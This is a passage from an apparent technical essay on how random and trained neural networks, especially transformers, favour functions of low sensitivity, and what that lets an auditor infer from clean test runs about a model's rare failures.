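If the correlation is 1 − *ε* in one layer, with *ε* small, it is about 1 − *χε* in the next. As a small disturbance passes through a layer, the activation function multiplies it by the slope *φ*′, and the weights then multiply its squared size by *σ<sub>w</sub>*² on average. So *χ* is the factor by which the squared distance between two neighboring inputs is typically multiplied at each layer. Poole and colleagues call the network ordered when *χ* is below 1, because the distance shrinks at every layer and the inputs merge. They call it chaotic when *χ* is above 1 and the distance grows until the correlation settles at a lower value. The boundary at *χ* = 1 is called the edge of chaos.

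For tanh, the map requires numerical integration. The error function, erf, has nearly the same shape and gives a closed formula:

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{erf}(u_1)\,\mathrm{erf}(u_2)] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2q^*c}{1+2q^*}.$$

With *σ<sub>b</sub>*² = 0.1, a weight scale of 1 gives *q*\* = 0.39 and *χ* = 0.80, and a weight scale of 3 gives *q*\* = 7.0 and *χ* = 2.13. The table shows how the correlation changes through the layers, assuming *q* starts at its fixed value. Two strings of 100 bits, coded as +1 and −1, have a starting correlation of 0.98 if they differ in one bit.

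| Layers passed | *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1, unrelated inputs | *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1, one bit in 100 flipped | *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 3, one bit in 100 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.984 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.987 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.990 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.994 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.08 |

At the small weight scale, even unrelated inputs produce almost the same pattern in the last layer, whereas flipping a single input bit at the large scale produces a nearly unrelated pattern.

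Suppose the network answers yes or no according to the sign of one final unit. Two Gaussian values with correlation *c* have different signs with probability arccos(*c*)/*π*. After ten layers, flipping one input bit therefore changes the answer 2% of the time at *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1 and 41% of the time at *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 3. For 100-bit strings, the average sensitivities are about 2 and 41, compared with 50 for a random function. Ten more layers raise the chaotic network's average sensitivity to about 48. Each of its layers roughly doubles a small difference until the difference has spread everywhere, much as the rounds of a cipher do.

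The formulas are exact only for infinitely wide layers, but simulations by Poole and colleagues with 1,000 units per layer matched them closely. Researchers are still working out corrections for narrower networks, for example in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026).

ReLU networks do not have a chaotic phase of this kind. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a network without biases, larger weights therefore enlarge the final output but never change its sign. The correlation map does not contain *σ<sub>w</sub>* at all:

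$$c^l = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big), \qquad c = c^{l-1}.$$

In a wide random ReLU network without biases, the function that maps the correlation between two inputs at one layer to their correlation at the next has a slope of exactly 1 at correlation 1. Biases can only lower this slope. Inputs still become more alike with depth, but slowly. Two unrelated inputs reach a correlation of 0.74 after five layers and 0.87 after ten, and a pair at 0.98 moves only to 0.981 in one layer. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that at the edge of chaos the correlation approaches 1 as a power of the depth rather than exponentially, so information about the input survives through more layers.

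### Which functions random weights produce

While the correlation map describes pairs of inputs, the prior over functions is the probability that random weights produce each possible function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this prior for a ReLU network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and so 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

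In the experiment, a few functions appeared repeatedly. The frequency of the *r*th most common function was close to 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. If that rule holds for every function, the most likely function is about 10<sup>39</sup> times as probable as the least likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because even ten billion draws are too few to measure the probability of functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

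The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and measured the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when later parts of a string repeat patterns from earlier parts. All the functions with high probability had low complexity. They explained this with a result from algorithmic information theory, which says that under certain conditions the probability of an output of a random process is at most

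$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where *K* is the complexity and *a* and *b* are constants of the process. The result does not prove that a network prefers some functions to others. It says that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple.

A simple function can still be very sensitive, as PARITY is. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, therefore studied sensitivity directly. They took wide random ReLU networks that classify strings of *n* bits by the sign of the output, and proved that for large *n* the average distance from a given string to the nearest one with the other classification is at least

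$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}.$$

They also proved that the number of random flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to *n*. In their simulations of networks with two hidden layers, it was about *n*/3. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible ones, changing the output takes one flip if someone picks the best bit, and two on average if the flips are random.

De Palma and colleagues give a rough argument for both results. If the output has a typical size of 1, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount of about 2/√*n*. Random flips partly cancel, so the variance of the total change after *h* flips is 4*h*/*n*, which reaches 1 when *h* is *n*/4. Someone who can choose the flips will pick the most effective bit each time. The largest of *n* Gaussian values is about √(2 ln *n*) times the typical size, and the chosen changes all move the output in the same direction,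 so *h* flips move it by *h*√(8 ln *n*/*n*). Setting this to 1 gives √(*n*/(8 ln *n*)), close to the exact result. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the proven formula gives about 4 chosen pixels, compared with roughly 260 random ones.

These distances are averages, and many strings lie close to a boundary between the two classes. De Palma and colleagues searched exhaustively from random strings of 100 bits and found that 38% had a neighbor, one bit flip away, with the other classification. The correlation map gives such a network an average sensitivity of about 6, so the strings with any sensitive positions must average about 16 each. The sensitivity is concentrated near the boundary, as it is for MAJORITY.

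De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. For random strings, the distance to the nearest input classified differently stayed near the 4.33 that the theory predicts for untrained networks. In a smaller experiment with 20 networks, this distance averaged 10.5 pixels for test images that the networks classified correctly and 2.3 pixels for those they got wrong. Training had moved the boundary away from most of the images but barely changed its distance from random strings.

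The two theorems also hold for other activation functions, but with different constants. With tanh in the chaotic phase, the distance to the nearest change is smaller by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. In the erf example with *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 3 and ten layers, that factor is about 44, which would reduce the 4 chosen pixels to less than one, so a single well-chosen flip would be enough.

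Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, showed that the preference for simple functions depends on such settings as well. Their analysis uses the Fourier expansion. Before taking its sign, the output of a very wide random network on bits coded as +1 and −1 is a sum of parities with random coefficients:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \sqrt{\mu_{|S|}}\;\omega_S \prod_{i\in S} x_i.$$

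The *ω<sub>S</sub>* are independent standard Gaussian variables, and *μ<sub>k</sub>* sets the typical weight of parities of *k* bits. The architecture and the weight scale determine the *μ<sub>k</sub>*, which in turn determine the prior.

For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and seven-bit inputs, the constant term accounted for more than 80% of the variance, and a single function made up over 10% of the draws. When Yang and Salman replaced ReLU with erf and raised *σ<sub>w</sub>*² to 4, no function appeared twice in 10,000 draws. With 32 layers and no bias terms, the bias toward simple functions vanished. All the *μ<sub>k</sub>* for odd *k* were equal and the rest were zero, so the network was equally likely to compute any function whose answer reverses when every bit flips. Knowing such a network's answer on one string therefore reveals its answer on the opposite string, but nothing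 about its answers on the other 126.

Yang and Salman also proved that, at every setting, *μ*<sub>0</sub> ≥ *μ*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *μ*<sub>4</sub> and so on, and likewise for the odd sizes. Large random weights can therefore remove the preference for parities of few bits, but they cannot create a preference for parities of many bits.

### Varying the prior in a seven-bit system

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the bias toward simple functions explains why trained networks generalize, meaning they do well on inputs outside their training data. They could not test this with their ReLU networks, because the bias barely changes with the weight scale and some other property might have been responsible for the generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used tanh networks, whose bias they could weaken by moving into the chaotic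 phase. They kept the seven input bits and the Lempel-Ziv measure, used ten layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million sets of weights at each of several values of *σ<sub>w</sub>* from 1 to 8.

At *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1 the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. As *σ<sub>w</sub>* rose, simple functions became less likely. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, so a function drawn uniformly would almost always be complex. At *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1 the probability of each function falls roughly as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, which cancels this growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. At *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 8 the probability falls too slowly to cancel the growth, so nearly all the functions drawn are complex.

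The prior at *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 8 is still far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. Since the average probability is 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>, one would appear about once in 30 trillion draws, so a sample of 100 million would be unlikely to contain any. The prior can therefore favor simple functions enormously, relative to a uniform choice, without visibly affecting what a random network computes.

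To test the effect on generalization, Mingard and colleagues picked a target function, trained networks until they gave the right answer on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would get half the test inputs wrong on average. On simple targets, networks that started at *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started at *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 8, which typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did poorly. An auditor who tests half the inputs and has to guess the outputs for the rest faces the same problem, and assuming that the function is simple helps only when the assumption is correct.

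The starting weights affect the trained network because training is more likely to find some of the functions that fit the data than others. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by the chance that a function with a given error rate would fit a random training set. The result closely matched how often training produced functions of each level of complexity, at both weight scales. To a first approximation, training behaved like drawing random weights until the network fit the data. Mingard and colleagues do not rule out that training adds biases of its own, and they expect such biases to be important in large models such as GPT-4.

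The pattern was similar on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Larger starting weights or more layers put networks deeper in the chaotic phase, and those networks made more errors on new images. There are far too many functions on images to measure the networks' prior over them directly, so the explanation for these networks relies on their similarity to the seven-bit case.

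The prior is exactly uniform only in a limit. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues considered infinitely wide tanh networks as both the depth and *σ<sub>w</sub>* go to infinity. The correlation between any two different inputs then falls to zero, so the answers become independent coin tosses and every function on *m* inputs has probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>.

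### Why usual initializations avoid the chaotic phase

Developers have a practical reason to avoid these settings. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight, and computes the gradients backward from the last layer to the first. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the variance of the backward signal is multiplied by the same *χ* at each layer. Over twenty layers in the erf example, this variance grows by a factor of more than three million when *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 3 and shrinks to about 1% of its original size when *σ<sub>w</sub>* = 1.

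Schoenholz and colleagues also calculated how many layers the correlation takes to approach its final value. In the ordered phase this depth scale is −1/ln *χ*, or 4.4 layers for *χ* = 0.80, and it becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. When they trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training succeeded only if the depth was not much greater than this scale. Very deep plain networks therefore have to start with *χ* close to 1.

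Common recipes for random weights start networks at the edge between the two phases. For ReLU networks, a standard choice is a weight variance of 2/*N* with no biases, which makes the slope of the correlation map exactly 1. De Palma and colleagues used this choice. The 2023 version of the paper by Mingard and colleagues notes that practitioners do not typically use the activation functions and weight scales that remove the bias toward simple functions. However, networks that start at the edge do not necessarily generalize well, according to studies cited in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

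Feedforward networks can thus behave much like a hash function if they have S-shaped activation functions, large weights and enough layers, but the usual initializations avoid those settings because such networks are hard to train and generalize badly. An auditor therefore has some reason to expect low average sensitivity from a network trained in the ordinary way. That expectation depends on the initial weights and on the data having simple structure, and it would not hold for a network whose weights someone set by hand.

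## Why transformers favor low-sensitivity functions

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other positions to each vector, and a small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. The answer usually comes from the final layer's vector at a single position, such as the last. Because this design differs from a plain feedforward network, the bias of random feedforward networks toward simple functions may not carry over to transformers, and it may not persist after training.

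Early evidence about training came from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018), which trained thousands of feedforward image classifiers and measured how quickly their output probabilities changed as the pixel values changed. One test followed an ellipse through the space of possible images, passing through three training images of handwritten digits. The networks were much less sensitive near the three digits than between them, where the images are blends that don't resemble normal handwriting. This shows that a network that is smooth on ordinary inputs can be much less smooth on unusual ones. Among networks that classified every training image correctly, the less sensitive ones tended to make fewer errors on new images.

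### Random and trained transformers on bit strings

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic measurements of sensitivity in transformers in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Each network took a string of 20 bits and output yes or no. For each random network, they estimated the average sensitivity from 10,000 strings and divided it by the string length. On this scale, PARITY has a sensitivity of 1 and a random function about ½.

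Researchers first drew the weights of transformers and LSTMs uniformly between −10 and 10, a much wider range than developers use. The transformers clustered at very low sensitivities, while the LSTMs were considerably more sensitive, though still below ½. With standard initial weights, both types had low sensitivity and the gap between them was smaller. The transformers' sensitivity per bit fell as the input strings grew longer, but that of LSTMs with large weights stayed high even at 200 bits.

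Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for PARITY on five bits among 10 million random LSTMs and 10 million random transformers. About one LSTM in 30,000 computed it, and no transformer did, so PARITY is at least about a hundred times rarer among random transformers than among random LSTMs. The result does not show that transformers compute PARITY less often than chance, because there are 4.3 billion functions on five bits and a uniform sample of 10 million would probably have missed PARITY too.

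To test the effect of training, Bhattamishra and colleagues next labeled 1,000 random 40-bit strings by coin toss and trained transformers and LSTMs until they reproduced every label. Sensitivity started low and rose during training in both, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Among 1,000 strings drawn from about a trillion, the chance that any two differ in a single bit is about one in 55,000, so the training set almost certainly contained no evidence about how flipping a single bit should affect the label. The difference must therefore have come from how the two types of network generalize to strings outside the training set.

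This preference helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Transformers struggled to learn the parity of 40 bits from 30,000 examples, while LSTMs learned it easily. When the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, the transformers learned it, but the LSTMs memorized the training set and did no better than chance on new strings. The transformers succeeded even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be the direct cause of this success.

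### How attention dilutes a single token

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the preference by following one flipped bit through the network. In an attention step, position *i* computes a score *a<sub>ij</sub>* for every position *j*. It turns the scores into weights and uses them to combine the vectors *y<sub>j</sub>*, after multiplying each by a table of learned weights *V*:

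$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_s e^{a_{is}}}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, V y_j.$$

The weights *w<sub>ij</sub>* are positive and sum to 1, so the result is an average. If every score lies between −*A* and *A*, no weight can exceed *e*<sup>2*A*</sup>/*n*. With *A* = 1 and 1,000 tokens, a single token gets at most about 0.7% of the total weight.

Flipping a bit changes the vector at its own position by a fixed amount, but the average at any other position only by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. The next layer averages that one large change, again with a weight of about 1/*n*, with many small changes that are already of that size. After any fixed number of layers, the effect on the output position is therefore still proportional to 1/*n*. A yes-or-no answer has to change by a fixed amount, so no single bit could decide it on a long enough input.

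This argument explains why PARITY is hard, but it also implies that FIRST is hard, and transformers learn FIRST well. They can do so by using larger attention scores. A position can give half of its attention to one token out of 1,000 by scoring that token about 7 points above the rest, since *e*<sup>7</sup> is about 1,100. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length. However, the attention weights sum to 1, so only a few tokens can get large weights, and in PARITY every bit matters.

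A transformer can also magnify small differences through layer normalization, a step that keeps the numbers in each vector on a similar scale. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y) + \varepsilon}}.$$

The constant *ε* is zero or very small and prevents division by zero. If the entries of a vector are almost equal, the denominator is tiny. Suppose the entries differ by only about 0.001 and flipping one bit out of 1,000 shifts one of them by 0.001. After normalization, the shift is about as large as the entries. Hahn and Rofin note that in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak used layer normalization to construct a transformer that computes PARITY, but could not find such a solution by training.

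Hahn and Rofin then calculated how much magnification a function requires. They define the blowup on an input as the product, over all layers, of the largest magnification at any position (plus 1, for technical reasons). For a transformer with *H* attention heads, which are separate attention steps running side by side in each layer, they proved that

$$C \cdot \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

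where *C* grows exponentially with the size of the weights. PARITY has average sensitivity *n*, so the right-hand side grows roughly as the square root of the length, and a transformer needs ever larger weights or ever more blowup. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows only as √*n*, and that of FIRST stays at 1, so neither needs growing amplification on average. Transformers that Hahn and Rofin trained on PARITY showed the predicted trade-off between weights and blowup, and it became more demanding on longer strings.

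### Why sensitive solutions are brittle

Amplification is large only when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. A random change of size *ρ* in the network's weights typically separates them by an amount related to *ρ*, which limits the amplification to a value that does not depend on the input length *n*. The effect of flipping one bit still shrinks as 1/*n*, so on a long enough input the altered network loses most of its sensitivity.

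Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about sharpness, which measures how much a small random change Δ to the weights *θ* alters the output *T*:

$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathrm{E}_x\, \mathrm{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a transformer with *k* layers, vectors of more than 12*k* entries and outputs of +1 or −1, they proved that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n} \;-\; k\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

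where *d* is the number of entries per vector and Ω(*d*) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to *d*. The last term is negligible in wide networks. For PARITY the bound is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. So however small the change to the weights, there are inputs long enough that the network's answers become about as bad as ignoring the input. For FIRST and MAJORITY the ratio as(*f*)/*n* goes to zero, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

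Training is unlikely to find and keep a solution that small changes to the weights destroy. Even a network that computes PARITY correctly at the lengths it trained on will fail on longer strings unless its weights are exactly right. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For FIRST and MAJORITY, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped as the error suddenly fell.

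They also tested whether the preference affects how a transformer fills in missing data. For random functions on 10 bits, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings and used each one to predict the remaining outputs. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small. When new transformers learned the original and completed functions in full, the solutions for the completed functions were also less sharp.

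The proof applies in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes which solutions are available but not how training moves among them. It covers only encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the result also holds for models that generate text, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

### Why a scratchpad makes PARITY easy

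The obstacle disappears if a transformer may write down intermediate results, a technique known as a scratchpad. To find the parity of 1011, it can write 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry follows from the previous one and the next input bit:

$$t_i = x_i + t_{i-1} \pmod 2.$$

Each step depends on only two bits, however long the string is, so its sensitivity is at most 2. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out this way. When sensitivity is bounded, their theorem gives no reason to expect sharp solutions. In their experiment with a scratchpad, sharpness remained low even on strings of around 300 bits.

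The process as a whole still computes PARITY. Flipping one input bit reverses every later entry on the scratchpad and the final answer. A transformer can therefore have low sensitivity in each step and maximum sensitivity in its final answer. Current language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the preference for smooth functions in a single step does not guarantee smooth final answers.

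### Long inputs and the sensitivity profile

Hahn and Rofin's theorem depends on average sensitivity. MAJORITY has a higher average sensitivity than FIRST, even though most strings have sensitivity 0 under MAJORITY and none do under FIRST. In 2026, Kövér and colleagues studied the full sensitivity profile of random transformers and showed that this difference matters.

They proved that if the weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded range, then with probability 1 the transformer has at least

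$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2k} - 5}$$

strings with sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length *n*. As before, *d* is the number of entries per vector and *k* the number of layers. With 768 entries and 12 layers, the size of the original base version of the encoder BERT, the exponent is about 27. A function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions has only one such string on average and has none 37% of the time. The prevalence of insensitive strings is therefore a property of transformers, and not just a result of there being many smooth functions.

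The proof starts with a single string. Strong magnification requires the entries of some vector to be nearly equal, which happens for only a small fraction of possible weights. For all other weights, flipping any one bit changes the output too little to cross the gap that Kövér and colleagues require between a yes and a no. The probability of an exception falls so quickly with length that its sum over all lengths is finite, so a random transformer has exceptions at only finitely many lengths.

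It follows that almost no choice of weights computes a function without insensitive strings at every length. This rules out both PARITY and FIRST, even though transformers learn FIRST reliably in practice.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Hahn and Rofin's prediction for long inputs | Kövér and colleagues' prediction for long inputs | Training at moderate lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
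| PARITY | *n* | none | brittle | failure | usually fails beyond 20 to 30 bits |
| FIRST | 1 | none | no problem | failure | succeeds |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8√*n* | most | no problem | none proved; success conjectured | succeeds |

FIRST does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" inputs and does not specify how large. A related result in the same paper suggests that the required length may be extreme. Kövér and colleagues prove that when *ε* is above zero, as it is in most software, a transformer with fixed weights can compute only constant functions once inputs are long enough. Their bound on the blowup is (1 + 1/√*ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *ε* = 0.00001, a common default, and 12 layers, this is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The bound on one bit's effect contains the square of that number divided by *n*, so it becomes restrictive only for inputs of something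 like 10<sup>60</sup> bits and guarantees nothing at the lengths of real prompts.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem at such lengths. Kövér and colleagues found that random transformers had profiles concentrated much more heavily at zero than the theorem requires, whichever initialization method they tried. This preference for low sensitivity persisted after training. It makes a transformer unlikely to be sensitive everywhere, but it does not rule out a password function.

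### Measurements on language models

Text requires a different measure because a word, unlike a bit, has no single opposite. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They tried ten random replacements for each word and counted how often the classification changed. Sensitivity again rose during training, and the more sensitive models had a larger gap between their accuracy on training reviews and on new ones. Unlike on bit strings, the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

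Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, reached a different result when they added a small amount of random noise to the vector of one token at a time. They argued that a random replacement word may be too far from the original to count as a neighbor. By their measure, transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs on language tasks. Transformers also reacted about equally to noise at every position, whereas LSTMs reacted most to noise in recent tokens. The choice of perturbation may explain the disagreement. It also limits what auditors can conclude from the result, because users can replace words in a prompt but cannot add noise to their vectors.

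A smaller experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues separates low sensitivity from reliance on few tokens. They trained a one-layer attention model on artificial texts whose label could be determined from either a rare marker token or a majority vote among common tokens. The model learned to use whichever signal a single token replacement was less likely to change. In one version, the marker appeared three times and the vote was three to two. Replacing one token could overturn the vote but could not remove all the markers, and the model learned to use the marker. In another version, the marker appeared once and the vote was twelve to five. One replacement could then remove the marker but could not overturn the vote, and the model learned to use the vote.

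In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) gave three pretrained language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B) sequences of 256 tokens and calculated how quickly the output changed with each token's vector. Only five to ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. The first and last tokens had the most influence, though every token had some influence.

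For an auditor, this concentration means that changing most tokens would usually have little effect, but changing one of a few tokens could have a large one. The result also conflicts with the even sensitivity that Vasudeva and colleagues reported, though the two need not agree because one study counted changes in the predicted class and the other measured rates of change in the output. Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a better summary. They used it to derive limits on the weight of high-degree Fourier terms that were two to ten times tighter than those from average sensitivity.

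The rise in sensitivity during training also has a counterpart in natural language. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made altered copies of a text dataset that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. Transformers trained on the real text soon stopped improving on interactions among few tokens but continued to learn those among many. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model stays as smooth as it was early in training.

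### Where the preference weakens or misleads

The preference depends on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 random weights, had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, and measured the sequences' complexity by how well they compressed. The standard design produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing the activation function with tanh or a sine wave made them more complex, as did enlarging the vectors after layer normalization. In small feedforward networks, layer normalization reduced the effect of large weights on complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low even in deep networks.

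Multiplying internal signals together, by contrast, raised complexity. Attention multiplies signals in this way, as do the gated layers in many recent language models, including Meta's Llama family. Teney and colleagues suggest that a transformer's components balance one another. If so, the preference comes from a particular combination of parts, and an auditor cannot assume that a new architecture will have it.

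A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a modular arithmetic task whose answer switches back and forth as a sum increases. On the versions where the answer switched most often, the networks fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded after the researchers tuned them toward more complex functions.

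In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in transformers trained on noisy inputs. They computed each label from a clean bit string, then flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network. A noisy string could have come from several clean ones, so the best guess about its label averages over them and is usually less sensitive than the true function. For large random functions, they calculate that 10% noise lowers the average sensitivity of the best guess from 0.5*n* to about 0.43*n*, and 20% noise lowers it to about 0.34*n*. Across 3,200 random functions that depended on only a few bits, transformers typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed to learn the true function.

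Most of these failures can be explained without a preference for simplicity, because a learner that minimizes its errors on noisy data should choose the smoother function anyway. To isolate the preference, Peters and colleagues chose a function for which the true rule and a much smoother one did almost equally well on noisy inputs. The transformers still learned the smoother rule. They could learn the true rule when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward was about the right strength. An auditor who tested the transformers trained without this reward on noisy strings would have seen scores close to the best the noise allowed, and no sign that the models had learned the wrong rule.

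Whether low sensitivity is desirable depends on the task. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words, and that practical tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than PARITY. They cite Michael Hahn, Dan Jurafsky and Richard Futrell, who in 2021 adapted sensitivity to text and proposed it as a measure of a task's difficulty. Arithmetic requires higher sensitivity, since changing any digit in a sum changes the correct answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a synthetic search task in which one token names the target and changing it changes the entire answer. The other tokens may matter less, so a function can have low average sensitivity across positions and still depend completely on one position.

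All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones auditors most need to assess. Many of the experiments used networks with a few layers and inputs of at most 40 bits. The largest language model tested, Gemma-2B, has roughly two billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and the developers of today's leading closed models do not publish their sizes. It is also unclear from these experiments whether sensitivity would rise or fall with scale. In the random transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues studied, sensitivity fell with width and rose with depth, and larger language models are usually both wider and deeper.

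## What smoothness lets an auditor infer

Trained transformers tend to have low average sensitivity, at least in the small models that researchers have measured. A limit on average sensitivity still leaves room for exceptions, whereas a limit that holds at every input lets an auditor draw conclusions about all inputs. An auditor who knows nothing about a model's smoothness can rely only on the number of clean tests.

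### Clean tests alone

A model that fails on a share *p* of some distribution passes *m* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For small *p* this is about *e*<sup>−*pm*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *pm* reaches ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After *m* clean tests, therefore, with 95% confidence,

$$p \le \frac{3}{m}.$$

The 95% means that if *p* were above the limit, fewer than one audit in twenty would come out clean. It is not the probability that *p* is below the limit.

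Ten thousand clean runs give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. A model that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. The model might also never fail, but the tests can't distinguish the two cases. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean runs.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. If a system has run without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub>, this observer should give it a *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance of another 10,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in 100,000. A strong prior opinion changes these odds, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. An observer who concludes from a thousand hours of testing that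 a system will probably run for a million must essentially have believed it already.

Software that controls aircraft would need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average before it fails, which is more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the 3/*m* bound, a test without failures would have to run three times as long to show that the failure rate is this low.

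Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, successive fixes cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more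 likely to fail on it too. Confirming that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. Billions of runs are expensive but conceivable. However, a person or a program must judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

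Smoothness lets an auditor treat one test as evidence about other inputs, provided the auditor has some reason besides the tests to believe the network is smooth.

### A limit on maximum sensitivity

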